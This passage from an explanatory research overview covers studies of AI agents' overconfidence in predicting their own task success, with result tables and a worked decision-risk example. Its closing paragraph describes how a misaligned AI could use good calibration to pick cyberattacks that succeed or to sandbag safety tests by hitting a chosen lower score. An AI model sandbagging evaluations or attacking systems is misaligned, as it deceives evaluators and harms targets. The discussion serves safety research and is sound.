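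The sample is two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some of the researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon automate research. The researchers acknowledge this and recruited collaborators who disagree. They call the findings tentative.

### How well AI agents predict their own success

A planner that knew how far to trust its own forecasts could correct for the curse even without exact checks. Researchers have started to measure this knowledge in AI agents by asking them to estimate their chance of success and comparing the estimates with the results.

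In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to forecast their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before trying them. Every model overestimated its success on average. Most models gave somewhat higher forecasts to the tasks they could solve, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this. Among Claude models, however, the more capable versions were less overconfident and better at telling which tasks they could solve. On longer tasks that involved fixing bugs in real software, all the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and models trained to reason at length did no better than the others.

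These gaps are ordinary bias rather than an effect of selection, because the averages cover every task, including the ones that looked hopeless. The optimizer's curse adds to this bias when an agent picks the most promising of several plans. A bias that raises every forecast equally doesn't affect which plan the agent picks, but weak discrimination does, because it means most of the variation in the forecasts is noise.

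Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found both problems in three leading models of the time. Each model attempted 100 difficult software tasks. Other copies of the same model estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after reading the finished code. The last two columns give the AUROC of these forecasts, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

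| Model | Tasks solved | Average forecast after reading the code | AUROC before the work | AUROC after reading the code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Reading the solution did not improve the forecasts and may have made them worse. All three models did worse after reading it, though with 100 tasks, each drop could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution draws attention away from how hard the task is. On one task, the model gave itself a 45% chance of success before starting and correctly named the main risk. A copy of the model that reviewed the code raised the forecast to 82%, but the code failed.

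A second opinion did not help much either. Before the work, the three models agreed 87% of the time on whether a task would succeed, but when they agreed they were right only 13% of the time. Asking the reviewers to look for bugs instead of checking correctness lowered their forecasts. Gemini's and Claude's forecasts fell more on failed attempts than on successful ones, which makes them more informative if the result holds up in larger samples. GPT's fell equally on both, and a simple statistical adjustment of the original forecasts worked better.

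The agent in Travis Smith's study had to predict a score range for each program before testing it. The score fell inside that range 32% to 61% of the time, depending on the version of the agent. In four of the five versions, most of the scores that missed the range fell below it. The forecasts didn't improve over the course of a run, although the agent could read its earlier predictions and results.

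Agents do better in some settings. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five openly available models on questions that mostly require long web searches. After an agent finished, its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no uncertainty measure they tried exceeded 0.60. Agents often changed direction, on average 8.5 times per attempt on one benchmark, so an early forecast was largely about a plan that the agent later abandoned. Using the final confidence to decide whether to start over worked better than interrupting the agent partway.

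The results may differ from those of the coding study because a web researcher can check an answer against every clue in the question, while the code reviewers could read the code but not run it. If so, the forecasts improved because the researcher could test the answers.

Training can also improve calibration. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model on simulated household tasks, rewarding it when its stated confidence matched the outcome. The average gap between confidence and success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the model solved as many tasks as before. Other 2026 papers report gains from related methods. *Prospective Hindsight* gives more weight in training to attempts whose results surprised the agent, and *Agentic Confidence Calibration* fits a simple model to the record of everything the agent did.

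But Hathidara also separated two skills that an overall score combines. The trained agent could recognize from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail. It had much more difficulty telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task, and showed only some sign of that ability early in an attempt. A planner needs the first skill to decide whether to act at all and the second to choose among plans for one goal.

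The evidence on the trend is mixed. Barkan and colleagues found improvement in only one family of models. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, however, judged models by how they used their confidence instead of asking them to state it, and found that models released since early 2024 show increasingly strong signs of the ability. Stronger models have since replaced the ones these studies tested.

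### What overconfidence means for risk

If a planner can decline to act, an inflated forecast does harm by making a bad plan look worth trying. Suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth −9, and doing nothing is worth 0. Acting is then better than doing nothing only if the chance of success is above 90%. The table assumes that the planner in the log-odds example, with errors of 1, follows this rule and takes its estimates at face value.

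| Plans compared | How often the planner acts | Success rate when it acts | Average result per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.5% | 57% | −0.05 |
| 1,000 | 78% | 58% | −2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 79% | −1.1 |

The weakest planner does almost no harm because it hardly ever finds a plan that looks good enough to try. The middle planner does the most harm. The strongest chooses better plans than the middle one, but it always acts and still loses on average. More capability can therefore make an uncorrected planner more dangerous at first and then somewhat less so. In this example, the planner would have to compare billions of plans before its choices were good enough to break even.

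A calibrated planner, whose forecasts match its success rate, would shrink the same million estimates and act only about once in 4,000 decisions. It would act so rarely because its errors are large. With errors half as large, it would act in a little over half of its decisions and make a net gain.

Barkan and colleagues tested this kind of decision. They offered each model a series of nine programming contracts, which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. A model that could predict exactly which tasks it would solve would have earned 50 cents per contract on average. GPT-4.1 stayed overconfident through its failures and made almost nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. Every model kept predicting a success rate above 50% even after failing half the time. The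 models' choices were roughly rational given their forecasts, so the losses came from errors in the forecasts.

Better calibration also helps an AI with harmful aims. An agent that attempts a cyberattack and fails may get caught, so one that can tell in advance which attacks will fail is more dangerous. Barkan and colleagues make a similar point about *sandbagging*, in which an AI deliberately scores below its ability on a safety test. To hit a chosen score, the AI has to predict which questions it would get right. An overconfident AI would score well below its target, which evaluators could probably notice. They conclude that overconfidence currently limits several ways a misaligned AI could cause harm, but warn that calibration could improve quickly in future models.
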